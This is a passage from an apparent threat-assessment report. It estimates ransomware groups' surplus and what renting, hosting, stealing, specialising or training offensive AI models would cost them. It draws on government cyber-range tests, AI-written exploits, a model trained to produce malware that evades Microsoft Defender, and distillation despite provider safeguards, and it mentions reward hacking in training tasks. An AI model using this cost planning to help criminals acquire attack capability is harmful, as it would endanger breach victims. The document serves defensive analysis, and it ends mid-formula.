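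A rough check suggests that these better entries account for much of the spending. Darkweb IQ counted 8,873 private offers of access in 2025, and Chapman gives an average asking price of $671 for that year. If every offer had sold at that price, the brokers would have made about $6 million, less than half of what Chainalysis traced.

In a ransomware service, the affiliate normally pays for access because the affiliate carries out the break-in. Chainalysis found that ransom payments were above their usual level in the 30 days after heavy spending on access brokers. That doesn't prove the purchases led to those ransoms, but it suggests that criminals are used to investments that pay off within weeks.

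Hosting costs are harder to estimate. Groups rent servers from companies that ignore complaints about criminal customers, and Chainalysis reports that sanctions on several of these companies in 2025 raised costs, without saying by how much. As a rough guide, Conti's reimbursements, which covered tools and outside services, came to about $2.3 million a year.

Converting the ransom to cash uses up another part of it. Gray and colleagues traced $17.9 million of Conti and Ryuk ransoms to the exchange Huobi, $14.4 million to Ren, a service that moves money between cryptocurrencies, and $12.6 million to Binance. But the ledger seldom shows what a group paid for laundering, because a launderer can hand over less cash than the coins are worth. A 15% loss is a reasonable working assumption, though the true figure could be well above or below it. Groups can avoid some of this cost by paying their people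 in cryptocurrency, as Conti did, because the employees then cash it out themselves.

Partners also steal from each other, and the person robbed can't go to the police. Conti's boss left with most of the wage money. In chats that Check Point Research examined, the administrator of The Gentlemen named only two rival services he would choose to work with. He noted that one of them, DragonForce, pays both its operators and its affiliates, which suggests that some services don't. Such thefts are rare but large, so a yearly percentage would be misleading. The surplus estimates below leave them out, so they lean high.

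### What groups have paid for tools

Black Basta's chats also contain malware prices, which give some idea of what a rich group considers expensive. The group had rented DarkGate, a loader (a program that gets onto a computer and then brings in other malware). DarkGate's developer had 28 subscribers and wanted to stop serving the public. According to Trellix, he offered Black Basta a year of exclusive use for $1 million.

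Black Basta took the cheaper option and told him it would rent the loader for several months in advance. The chats show a transfer of 0.75 bitcoin, a five-figure sum at the time. The group also mentioned buying a $15,000 tool from him for remotely controlling a victim's computer without the user noticing. Security Affairs' *Leaked Black Basta chat logs reveal internal conflicts* reports an offer of a private loader at $84,000 a month. That is just over $1 million a year, so it may well be the same offer.

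Black Basta seems to have paid about $4,000 for a month's use of IcedID, which, like DarkGate, is malware that helps attackers gain access. FinCEN's figures put the group's ransoms at about $46 million a year, so it could presumably have afforded the $1 million for sole use of DarkGate. It apparently didn't think keeping DarkGate from 28 other customers was worth the extra money. Affiliates and operators of The Gentlemen were even less willing to spend, and mocked a $15,000 asking price for the code of a tool built on free software.

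Black Basta was more willing to invest time. Its main programmer, yy, had spent two years on Breaker, a private tool for controlling computers after a break-in, because the group wanted to stop relying on widely available ones. At Conti's average wage, two years of one person's work would cost about $43,000. Yy was senior enough to earn a good deal more than that, but the group could spread the cost over many months instead of paying up front.

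Black Basta had trouble finding good programmers even when it had cash. When police took down Qakbot, a loader it had depended on, the group needed a year to develop a replacement called Pikabot. Gg complained that the new programmer wasn't as good as Qakbot's, but still tried to persuade him to move to Russia, offering money, housing and help with documents. A group that wanted its own AI would also have to compete for skilled people.

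### What is left to invest

Disposable surplus can be written as:

**Surplus = (R × s × (1 − c) − K) × (1 − m)**

R is the total ransom collected in a year, and s is the share that the operator or affiliate keeps. Cashing out takes a fraction c of that share. K is the cost of staff, access, tools, hosting and protection. The members take a fraction m of the profit, and the rest is available to invest.

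The first of three cases is the top group, which collects $130 million, close to BlackCat's average and Akira's recent pace. The second is the average group, which collects $9.6 million. The operators of both groups keep 20%. The third is an ordinary affiliate who works with two partners under a 90/10 split, so each of the three keeps 30% of every ransom. Together they attack 14 victims a year and four pay, close to the 28% payment rate that Chainalysis reported for 2025. Each ransom is $190,000, the amount in a negotiation leaked from The Gentlemen.

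| | Top group's operator | Average group's operator | Ordinary affiliate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ransoms in a year (R) | $130 million | $9.6 million | $760,000 |
| Share kept (s) | 20% | 20% | 30% |
| Share in dollars | $26 million | $1.9 million | $228,000 |
| After a 15% cash-out loss (c) | $22 million | $1.6 million | $194,000 |
| Running costs (K) | $5 million | $500,000 | $19,000 |
| Profit | $17 million | $1.1 million | $175,000 |
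| Surplus if members take half (m) | **$8.6 million** | **$570,000** | **$87,000** |

The running costs are estimates. For the top group, a payroll like mango's and expenses like Conti's would cost about $4 million a year, and the estimate adds another $1 million for bribes and security. The average group's $500,000 covers ten people at Conti wages, with the rest going to servers and tools. The affiliate's costs are a third of the total for 14 purchases of access at $671 each and a loader at $4,000 a month.

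After the ransoms themselves, the operator's share affects the result most. If that share is 10%, the top operator's surplus falls from $8.6 million to $3 million, and the average operator's from $570,000 to about $160,000. Doubling the cash-out loss to 30% would cost the top operator only about $2 million. Among the 75 smaller groups, an operator who takes 20% of $3.3 million in ransoms has roughly $560,000 left after cash-out, and the same $500,000 in running costs would use up nearly all of it.

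Conti in 2021 is the strongest example of a large surplus. If it kept only 20% of its $180 million in ransoms, it had about $12 million left after cash-out costs and its yearly expenses of $19 million. But if it kept all of every ransom that showed no split, its average share was closer to 58%, and it had about $70 million left.

The boss's $95 million wallet makes the higher figure easier to believe, though some of that money may have come from Ryuk. The $70 million is still close to an upper limit, because some of the undivided ransoms may have gone to affiliates after a second transfer, and the group would have had that much only if the boss took nothing more for himself.

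A group has to pay for wages and servers, but its leader can choose to live on less. The top operator could then invest the full $17 million a year, or save it for five years and have about $85 million. The US indictment alleges that LockBit's administrator received more than that in about the same time.

Affiliates can also build up large sums, because as a group they receive most of the ransom money. In July 2024, police seized a server that an alleged Scattered Spider member controlled. It held about $36 million in cryptocurrency, and he moved another $8.4 million during the seizure. The total, about $44 million, is over five times the top operator's yearly surplus in the table, although some of it may have belonged to his partners.

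## What it costs to rent, steal or host an existing AI model

Renting access costs tens of dollars a month for light use. Hosting a strong open-weight model costs hundreds of thousands of dollars a year, mostly for chips.

### Subscriptions and metered access

AI companies sell access to their models by subscription or by metered use. A subscription gives one person a monthly allowance for a fixed fee. With metered use, the customer's software sends requests to the model and the company charges by the token, a chunk of text usually a little shorter than a word. Z.ai, a Chinese company, sells both for GLM-5.3, one of the strongest open-weight models. Subscriptions cost $18 to $168 a month, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Metered use costs $1.40 per million tokens that the model reads and $4.40 per million that it writes.

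An agent uses far more tokens than a person chatting, because it rereads the record of its work at every step. A long attack test can use 100 million tokens, which would cost $140 even if the model only read text. The real price is lower, probably because companies discount text the model has just processed. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that such a test costs about $46 with GLM-5.2, the previous version. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, gives about $85 for Opus 4.5 and 4.6, two closed models from the American company Anthropic, and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro.

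A criminal who ran one test of that size every working day would pay about $22,000 a year for Opus, $12,000 for GLM-5.2 and $300 for DeepSeek. Price is a small obstacle. Getting and keeping an account is harder, because Anthropic and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, require organisations to register before using the models that are best at attacking software.

### Renting chips

A group that wants to host a model itself has to pay for chips whether or not it is using them. The formula is:

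**Cost = number of chips × hours × price per GPU-hour**

Eight chips running all year use 8 × 8,760 = 70,080 GPU-hours. Eight is a sensible number because AI chips usually come in servers of eight and the best open models are too big for one chip. GLM-5.3, for example, has 320 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights), which take up about 640 gigabytes of memory at two bytes each. Eight of Nvidia's H100 chips have 640 gigabytes in total, which leaves no room for the text the model is working on. A group could compress the weights to one byte each, or 320 gigabytes, with some loss of quality. Eight H200s, the next chip up, have over 1,100 gigabytes, enough for the uncompressed model and the text.

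EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives estimated market prices for GPU rental on 28 November 2026. The cloud company Nebius raised its GPU rental prices on 1 October, according to TMTPost's *GPU租赁最高涨21%，云计算服务提供商Nebius盘前涨超9%*.

| Nvidia chip | Market estimate, 28 November | Eight for a year | Nebius, from 1 October | Eight for a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
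| H100 | $2.95 | $207,000 | $4.50 | $315,000 |
| H200 | $6.88 | $482,000 | $5.40 | $378,000 |
| B200 | $9.52 | $667,000 | $8.50 | $596,000 |
| B300 | $10.85 | $760,000 | $9.50 | $666,000 |

The market estimate for the H200 rose 14.7% in one week, which may be why it is so far above Nebius's October price. A fair estimate for renting eight H200s is $380,000 to $480,000 a year.

Prices for the same chip also vary a lot between sellers. In mid-October, customers of smaller cloud companies were paying $2.74 an hour for an H100, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). IntuitionLabs, a consultancy, found list prices on 10 October of $3.99 at Runpod and Lambda and $6.88 for Amazon's on-demand service. Low prices tend to go to customers who sign long contracts in their own name, so a criminal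 group renting through a front company would more likely pay the advertised price or more.

Renting chips has also become more expensive. A one-year H100 contract cost $1.70 per GPU-hour in October 2025 and $2.35 by March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*. Chips to rent without a contract had sold out by then, so a group with enough money might still have had trouble finding a server.

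A group doesn't need a server all year, though. Renting eight H200s for 30 days costs about $40,000 at the November price (5,760 GPU-hours). A group could save its targets for that month and then end the rental.

### Staff, and whether hosting is worth it

A group that hosts its own model needs someone to set up the server, keep the model running and fix the software around it when it breaks. At the wages Conti paid its ordinary staff, that person would cost about $22,000 a year. Someone who can do the work well would probably cost more, because skilled people can find legal jobs. Black Basta struggled to hire good programmers even with plenty of cash. In the United States, a professional who tests companies' security earns about $60 an hour, or $125,000 a year full-time. The job is different, but the pay is a reasonable estimate of what a skilled person would cost.

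Adding one such person brings the yearly cost of hosting GLM-5.3 on eight H200s to between $400,000 and $600,000. The compressed version on eight H100s would cost roughly $230,000 to $440,000.

Metered access is much cheaper for most users. Eight H200s cost $482,000 a year, enough to pay for about 10,500 of the 100-million-token tests at GLM-5.2's price of $46 each. A group would have to run 29 tests a day, all year, before its own server became cheaper, or 12 a day with eight H100s at $207,000. Few ransomware groups attack on that scale, so most would be paying the extra almost entirely for independence and privacy. An affiliate who expects to lose an account now and then, and can open another for $18, has little reason to pay for either.

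### Stolen accounts and stolen computing

Criminals can also steal the login to a company's AI account and use the model at that company's expense. In 2024 Sysdig, a cloud security company, calculated that a thief could at worst run up more than $46,000 a day in AI charges through one victim's cloud account, if the thief used everything the account allowed. That would pay for about 540 of AISI's tests at $85 each.

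A thief can also use a stolen cloud account to rent chips. Eight H100s on Amazon's on-demand service cost the account holder $55 an hour, which is about $1,300 a day or $40,000 a month. A thief who went unnoticed for a year would save the whole cost of self-hosting, but the company would probably notice a new $40,000 charge on its monthly bill. Cloud companies also limit how many AI chips an account can rent, and they may have none available.

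Theft is therefore better suited to short bursts of work. It also gives less independence than paying, because both the AI company and the real owner can shut down a stolen AI account, and a thief who runs an open-weight model on hijacked chips can lose access to them in the middle of an attack. A rich group would probably prefer to pay $40,000 for a month on a reliable server. Theft matters more to affiliates, who have less money and often already have stolen logins.

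### What an AI-run attack costs in tests

Judging the price of chips or tokens requires knowing how much attacking the money buys. AISI measures this with cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that researchers build with weaknesses for an attacker to find. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a company network with about 20 computers. The attack takes 32 steps, starting from a foothold inside the network, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. AISI gave each model ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens.

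GLM-5.2 reached step 11 on average, about a third of the way through the attack, at about $46 per attempt. Opus 4.5 got about as far for $85, and DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse for $1.19. A professional paid $60 an hour would complete the whole attack in 20 hours, for $1,200.

That changed within a month. Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, released Kimi K3 in July, and AISI tested it together with CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model completed an average of 17 steps and finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The range has no defenders watching the network and doesn't penalize agents for setting off alarms, so a real company should be harder to attack.

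AISI has since built ranges with better security. One of them, Doing Life, is a small company network with antivirus on every machine and weaker login methods turned off. On three new ranges, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model released in November, did about as well as Claude Mythos 5, a strong closed model that Anthropic released in June. Neither model completed the hardest range (AISI, *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). A successful run cost about $42 (Faisal, *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*, 2026).

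#### Agents against human professionals

In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) had ten professionals and several AI agents look for flaws in a university's computer science network of about 8,000 machines, with the university's permission. A real network like this is messier than a simulated one. Each professional received $2,000 and committed to at least ten hours of work. The researchers scored each flaw by how serious it was and how hard it was to find and exploit.

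The study's own agent system, ARTEMIS, came second overall in a version that cost $59 an hour, scoring 95 points against 111 for the best human. Nine of the 11 flaws it reported were real. A version that cost $18 an hour came seventh, ahead of half of the professionals, but only six of its 11 reports were real.

These prices leave out some of the labour. A researcher watched the agents the whole time and could stop them, and someone from the university's IT department monitored the network. A criminal would worry less about breaking things but would still want to know whether the agent was about to alert the victim. The models were from 2025, so the same money probably buys a better attacker now.

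AISI also had to spend staff time checking AI reports when it tested the security of its own cloud system. One model used less than £150 of tokens to find a way for an ordinary user to reach other users' data, and the whole project used less than £1,000. But when AISI had AI search the system's source code for flaws, its most experienced engineers had to pick the important reports out of the noise. That approach took the most human time, though it had looked cheap at the start.

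#### The price of a working exploit

An exploit is code that uses a flaw in a program to do something the program's owner doesn't allow. Software makers often publish a fix before it reaches all their users, and an attacker can study the fix to work out the flaw. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, tested whether GLM-5.3 could do this for the Firefox browser. Without human help or internet access, the model produced working exploits for six recent versions at about $1,000 each. Opening the resulting web page in one of those versions would have exposed files on the user's computer.

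The Epoch AI researchers couldn't repeat this with Google's Chrome (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). They thought better instructions or a stronger model might succeed.

Anthropic ran a similar study with Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model that it has restricted access to. The model turned eight of 18 Firefox fixes into exploits that could run an attacker's code. It also built eight exploits from 21 fixes to the core of Windows, each giving an ordinary user account full control of the machine.

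At $1,000, a browser exploit is cheap but not obviously a good purchase for a ransomware group. It stops working on each computer that gets the update, and the attacker still has to lure people to a malicious page. Brokers sell entry into a company for an average of $439. Exploits would become more attractive if that cheap access became scarce, or if a group wanted to attack hundreds of organisations at once through the same software.

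### How far open models trail

Researchers usually measure the gap between open-weight and closed models by how many months ago the best closed models were as good as today's best open model.

In July 2026, AISI put the gap in cyber ability at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The four-month figure comes from 70 short tasks that each test one skill, on which GLM-5.2 matched models released four months earlier. The seven-month figure comes from the cyber ranges, and AISI has less confidence in it because it has fewer ranges than tasks. CAISI also found that GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6, which was four months older.

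GLM-5.3 was further behind, scoring 160 on Epoch AI's combined measure of several cybersecurity tests, while the two best closed models scored 171. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, estimates the lag from when closed models reached a similar score. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, list GPT-5.4 at 157 in March and GPT-5.5 at 162 in April, and warn that some scores rest on only a few tests.

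The results for Kimi K3.1 Pro suggest that the gap hasn't changed much since. Moonshot released the weights in November, about five months after Mythos 5 came out, though Anthropic had a stronger model by then.

How much a five-month lag matters depends on how fast the best models improve. In February 2026 AISI estimated that the length of cyber task a model could complete 80% of the time was doubling every 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. AISI measures length by how long the task takes a human expert. At that rate, a model four months behind can handle tasks a bit over half as long as the best model can, and a model seven months behind, about a third as long. The newest closed models have done better than this trend predicts, so the gap may be larger.

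The gap between open and closed models is clearest on the hardest tasks. In a joint test, UK AISI and CAISI gave models 41 known flaws in the part of Chrome that runs code from websites. The best closed models produced exploits that let an attacker run any code they liked for 20 of the 41, on average. Kimi K3 produced none. The AI security firm Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 multi-stage attacks, and it completed three of them at least once. That was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

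The gap between closed and open models is probably smaller for a criminal than these comparisons imply. The joint test turned off the American models' safeguards, which paying customers can't do, while Kimi K3 attempted the attacks with its safeguards on. A ransomware group that rents a closed model gets a version that refuses some requests, and the provider may report the group. That version may be less useful to the group than an open model that is half a year older. Ransomware victims are also often poorly defended, and an attacker who can get in through an unpatched device or with a stolen password doesn't need a new Chrome exploit.

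The gap could widen in 2027. EconoTimes reported on 28 November that US limits on computing power might delay Z.ai's GLM-5.5 until then and lengthen the time between Moonshot's releases from six months to a year or more. Groups that host their own models would then be using the current ones for longer, but those can already break into a simulated company network for about $42.

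## What it costs to train an offensive model

Kyle Avery, a researcher at the security company Outflank, trained an open-weight model to write malware that Microsoft Defender for Endpoint, a common security product for businesses, would not detect. He wanted to know whether a small model could beat much larger ones at a single task. His conference talk, *Training Specialist Models* (2025), lists $250 for 13 hours of training on eight H100 chips and $1,100 for another 56 hours, a total of $1,350 for 552 GPU-hours. The same work would cost about $1,600 at November 2026 prices.

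The malware got past the Microsoft product about 8% of the time, according to Windows Central, and the project took Avery about three months. A US security tester paid $125,000 a year earns about $31,000 in that time, so Avery's time was worth about twenty times as much as the chips.

Specialising a small model generally costs more in people and data than in computing power. A group also has to compare the result with models it can download for free, such as Kimi K3.1 Pro, which can already break into a simulated company network for about $42 a run.

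### Chips

The computing cost depends mostly on the size of the model and the length of the training. Avery's model has 7 billion parameters, about a hundredth of DeepSeek R1's 671 billion. DeepSeek made R1 by further training V3, a general model it already owned, and put the computing cost of that further training at $294,000. This is roughly what it cost to specialise a very large model in step-by-step reasoning. MiniMax, another Chinese company, reported about $535,000 for similar training of its M1 model in 2025. Both companies assumed a price of around $2 per GPU-hour. At November's H100 price, the costs would be about $430,000 and $760,000.

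Leading AI companies spend much more on this stage. Mechanize, which makes training tasks, estimates that a developer spends about $2,400 on computing for each task during reinforcement learning. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in that business for the research organisation Epoch AI, report the estimate. Training on a thousand tasks at that rate would cost $2.4 million.

A small model is cheap to run. Seven billion parameters take up about 14 gigabytes at two bytes each, so the model fits on one H100, which costs $26,000 a year to rent. Renting eight costs $207,000. If a small specialised model could replace a large general one, the saving in one year would be more than a hundred times Avery's chip bill. But his model does one small part of an attack, and a group would still need something else to navigate the victim's network.

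### People

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics put median pay in 2024 at about $125,000 for information security analysts and $141,000 for computer research scientists, the closest category to machine-learning research. The best-known researchers earn far more. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in 2025 that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. A ransomware group does not need to compete for those people, because specialising a model mostly means applying published methods.

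A team of three machine-learning researchers and two security specialists would cost about $670,000 a year at US median pay, or $108,000 at Conti's average wage of $1,800 a month. Conti found competent programmers at that wage, but people who can train models have better offers. The lead researcher would probably cost roughly the US median, while the assistants might work for much less.

AI could reduce labour costs. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish expects AI to do more of the work of improving training methods. Much of the work of specialising a model is ordinary programming, such as preparing data and fixing failed runs, and coding agents can already do a good deal of it. A group that used a closed model for this would again depend on a provider, but only until training finished.

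### Practice tasks with checkable answers

Reinforcement learning needs an environment, where the model can try things, and a way to score the results. In one of Barber and Denain's examples, the environment is a software project with a bug. The model tries to fix the bug, and an automatic grader runs the project's tests to check whether the fix worked.

Security already has an equivalent in capture-the-flag exercises, which teachers and hobbyists have run for decades. The player breaks into a deliberately insecure program to find a hidden piece of text, called the flag. A computer can score the attempt by checking whether the text is correct.

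AI companies pay specialist suppliers for environments and tasks. These are the prices that Barber and Denain collected:

| What the AI company buys | Typical price |
|---|---|
| One task | $200 to $2,000, and rarely $20,000 |
| A working copy of a website | About $20,000 |
| A good copy of a complex product such as Slack | About $300,000 |
| A contract with one supplier | Often six or seven figures a quarter |
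| Sole use of an environment or task | Four to five times the shared price |

A thousand tasks would therefore cost between $200,000 and $2 million, less than the $2.4 million that a leading company would spend on computing to train with them. Barber and Denain point out that poor tasks may waste that computing, so a developer saves little by buying cheap ones.

A ransomware group would probably have to make its own training tasks. The suppliers work for AI companies and mostly sell tasks in programming and office work, such as filing expense reports. The group could start from free security exercises, but it would still have to check them. Models in training often find ways to score well without doing the task, such as looking up the solution. Developers call this reward hacking, and the people Barber and Denain interviewed named resistance to it as the most important quality in a task.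 One founder said that making a task resistant takes many rounds of checking.

A model learns nothing from a task it always fails or always passes, and one researcher suggested dropping a task once the model succeeds about 70% of the time. A group that kept training would therefore need a steady supply of harder tasks.

Ransomware groups have an advantage in writing training tasks because they employ people who break into networks for a living. According to the interviewees, writing good tasks takes knowledge of the field more than skill in machine learning. But one founder said the hard part is managing experts and checking their work, rather than finding them.

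### Copying a stronger model

A group can avoid some of this work by recording how a stronger model solves problems and training a weaker one to imitate it. Most of the cost is then the stronger model's output, and one team has published what it spent.

*Feyospace-v1* (Li, W and colleagues, 2026) describes how seven people specialised three of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models in cybersecurity. An early, self-funded phase cost $36,070, of which about 93%, or $33,500, went on collecting stronger models' outputs and filtering out the bad ones. The $36,070 excludes later training runs and the team's time. At US pay of $125,000 a year each, one month of full-time work by seven people would cost about $73,000, twice the recorded budget.

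The three models improved by an average of 24% on CyberGym, a test built on known flaws in real software, and by 10% on a collection of capture-the-flag exercises. The best model solved 63% of CyberGym's tasks and ranked tenth on its public leaderboard on 1 September 2026, ahead of every other model of similar size. This is a strong result for a small team with little money, and the best published evidence that a group without a large company behind it could specialise a model well.

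The team depended on closed models, though, and their makers restrict this kind of copying. Li and colleagues report that the companies introduced new defences in August 2026, while the project was under way. A criminal group copying a closed model would also risk losing access partway through, although nobody could take away the trained model once it was finished. Copying an open-weight model would remove the risk of losing access, but the group would be learning from a weaker model.

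### What the extra training achieved

In *Cyber-Zero* (2025), an academic study, extra training raised scores by an average of 11.4 percentage points across three sets of security exercises, and the trained models solved exercises more cheaply than the alternatives. In the same study, a model that others had trained extensively on ordinary programming did worse on the exercises than the general Qwen model of the same size. A criminal group therefore can't assume that a good programming agent will also be a good attacker, and it probably needs data from security work.

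In the same experiments, larger models did predictably better than smaller ones. Extra training improves a small model, but a larger one may well outperform it without that training.

Another project, *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* (2025), trained Qwen models of 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters and tested them on three sets of exercises, one of which consists of 100 puzzles from a website for high-school students. Solving more of these puzzles is fairly weak evidence of skill in a real attack, because each puzzle has a planted weakness and a known answer, and a company's network may have neither. A model that gets better at single puzzles may still lose track during a long attack like the one on AISI's simulated network.

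CyberGym is closer to real work because it tests models on flaws in software that people use, but it still leaves out most of what an intruder does after getting in. A higher score on any of these benchmarks wouldn't necessarily mean more ransoms.

### Three budgets

The table gives costs for three projects of different sizes. The first repeats Avery's project at current prices. In the second, three people work for six months, spend about as much on a stronger model's outputs as Li and colleagues did, and rent eight H200s for a month. In the third, the five-person team works for a year and trains a large model on a thousand tasks, using as much computing per task as a leading AI company would.

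| | One specialist | Small team | Professional project |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, at US pay | $31,000 | $188,000 | $670,000 |
| Data | Nothing bought | $34,000 | $200,000 to $2 million |
| Chips | $1,600 | $40,000 | $2.4 million |
| **Total** | **$33,000** | **$260,000** | **$3.3 million to $5.1 million** |

At Conti's wages, the first project would cost about $7,000 and the second about $106,000. The third would still cost at least $2.7 million, because most of the money goes on chips and data, and criminals pay at least as much for chips as everyone else.

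These totals are optimistic because they don't include failed attempts. Avery's $1,350 covers two training runs, but Windows Central puts his spending at $1,500 to $1,600, which suggests that he spent a little on other attempts. For the professional project, one failed run could cost more than the small team's entire budget.

### Why the advantage wears off

Developers keep releasing better open-weight models, so a group that has paid to specialise an old model may find that a newer one does as well without extra training.

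Suppose open-weight models keep to AISI's estimate that the length of cyber task a model can handle doubles every 4.7 months, and specialising multiplies that length by some factor *g*. The next generation of ordinary models then catches up after:

**Lead in months = 4.7 × log₂(g)**

If specialising doubles the length of task a model can complete, the lead lasts 4.7 months. If it increases that length by half, the lead lasts 2.7 months, less than the three months Avery needed to build his model. Even a fourfold gain lasts only about nine months. Nobody has measured *g* for these projects, but test scores that rise by 10% to 25% don't suggest it is very large.

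A starting model goes out of date quickly. Avery's work, presented in August 2025, used Qwen 2.5. By that month, CTF-Dojo was already training Qwen 3. A year later, Li and colleagues started from Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.8. A model from another company can overtake even faster. Within a month of GLM-5.2's test on AISI's simulated network, Kimi K3 had got further through the same attack.

Specialising can still make sense in some cases. A group could reuse its practice tasks and recorded solutions to train the next release, paying for little beyond computing time, which makes the data a better investment than the trained model. Some skills may also never appear in general releases, because developers trained their models to refuse the work or had no reason to teach it. Writing malware that evades a particular security product is probably one such skill. But it also goes out of date, because Microsoft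 updates Defender even when no new model comes out.

If US limits on Chinese companies' computing power slow the release of new open-weight models in 2027, the lead would last longer. A lead of 9.4 months instead of 4.7 would double every figure above.

Specialising a model is therefore best treated as a running cost. Employing the small team all year would cost $375,000 at US wages, and retraining every five months would add about $100,000 a year for chips. Including some fresh data, a group would need around half a million dollars a year to stay ahead of the models others can download for free.

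### Training from scratch

Developers measure the size of a training run in operations, each a single addition or multiplication. Large runs take so many that people write the number as a power of ten, such as 10²⁵, which is a one followed by 25 zeros.

An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second at best. In practice a chip spends part of its time waiting for data or for other chips, and 40% of the maximum is a reasonable figure for a well-run project. That leaves 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, so a run of 10²⁵ takes:

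**10²⁵ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹⁰ seconds of chip time**

**2.5 × 10¹⁰ ÷ 3,600 = 6.9 million GPU-hours**

A run of 10²⁶ takes ten times as long. The table shows the cost of both runs at the three H100 prices from EconoTimes for October and November 2026.

| | 10²⁵ operations | 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|
| GPU-hours | 6.9 million | 69 million |
| Chips needed to finish in 90 days | 3,200 | 32,000 |
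| At $2.74, the price of completed rentals | $19 million | $190 million |
| At $2.95, the market estimate | $20.5 million | $205 million |
| At $3.53, the median advertised price | $24.5 million | $245 million |

The cost depends heavily on how efficiently the team uses its chips. A team that got 20% utilization instead of 40% would pay twice as much, and a first-time team would very likely get less than 40%. Chip prices could also change. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden surplus of servers in recent weeks. If H100 prices fell by half, the smaller run would cost about $10 million.

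DeepSeek's published figures provide a check on the sum. The company reported that training V3, the general model behind R1, took 2.8 million GPU-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. At the same useful speed, that is about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, less than half the smaller run in the table. DeepSeek put the cost of the run at $5.6 million. At November's H100 price, it would be $8.2 million. V3 was one of the best open-weight models in the world when it came out in December 2024, and many people took the $5.6 million to be the cost of building it.

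### The final run is a fraction of the bill

DeepSeek said the $5.6 million figure for V3 excluded its earlier research and trial runs. The company also needed chips, and SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek had spent well over $1 billion on servers, though it used them for many projects besides V3.

Trial runs are expensive. Developers train many small models to compare designs and mixtures of data before starting a large run, so that they don't discover three months into it that they chose the wrong design. Some of the larger attempts still fail. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion in 2024 on computing for research and training. The final runs of the models it released accounted for a minority of that. According to Barber and Denain, projections put the company's spending on research computing at around $19 billion by 2026.

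Staff are the other large cost. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) estimated in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* that research staff pay, including equity, made up 29% to 49% of the cost of developing several leading models.

Suppose the final run uses a third of the computing, which is probably generous to the developer, and staff account for a third of the whole budget. The model trained with 10²⁵ operations would then cost roughly $61.5 million in computing and $92 million in total. The larger one would cost about $920 million in total.

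A group that copied published methods could skip many of the experiments. If it needed no trial runs at all, the totals would fall to about $31 million and $310 million, but a newcomer is unlikely to manage that. Li and colleagues, who were skilled enough to reach the top ten of a public leaderboard, started from open-weight models because they considered training a leading model from scratch beyond most independent teams.

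After its first stage of training, a model only predicts text and needs further training before it can act as an agent. A group that builds its own model therefore also has to pay for all the work of specialising it, including the practice tasks.

### What that much computing buys

Until December 2026, outsiders had to guess how much computing went into the best closed models because the companies kept the figures secret. Anthropic then released some of its figures. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) reported that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that were the most capable of their time, used less than 10²⁶ operations, and that "in many cases they used considerably less." *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a LessWrong post, reports McCandlish as saying that the count includes the later stages of training.

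On the figures above, the final run for a model near the frontier may have used at most $205 million of rented chips, and perhaps far less. This is less than many outsiders had assumed. The user backslashN worried that clusters too small for governments to monitor might soon be enough to train dangerous models. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that "most" leaves room for exceptions, and that Anthropic's largest models of the year could well have used more.

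The disclosure probably does less for criminals than backslashN feared. McCandlish credited much of the recent progress to better training methods, and IT之家 reports that Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors. Those methods are secret, so a newcomer who spent the same $205 million would end up with a worse model. If a model's quality depends more on knowledge and less on computing than outsiders thought, a ransomware group's obstacle is partly recruiting rather than money, and the people who know these methods already work for companies that pay them extremely well.

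### The same capability gets cheaper every year

The spread of better methods also lowers the price of any given level of ability. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, measured this effect for image recognition. They found that by 2019, developers needed 44 times fewer operations to train a program as accurate as AlexNet, which dates from 2012. Computer hardware improved about elevenfold over the same period at the historical rate. The two gains multiply, so the same result became roughly 480 times cheaper in seven years.

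Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated the rate for modern language models. They combined the results of 179 models on 38 tests into a single capability score, and then fitted this relationship:

**capability = k × log(operations) + b**

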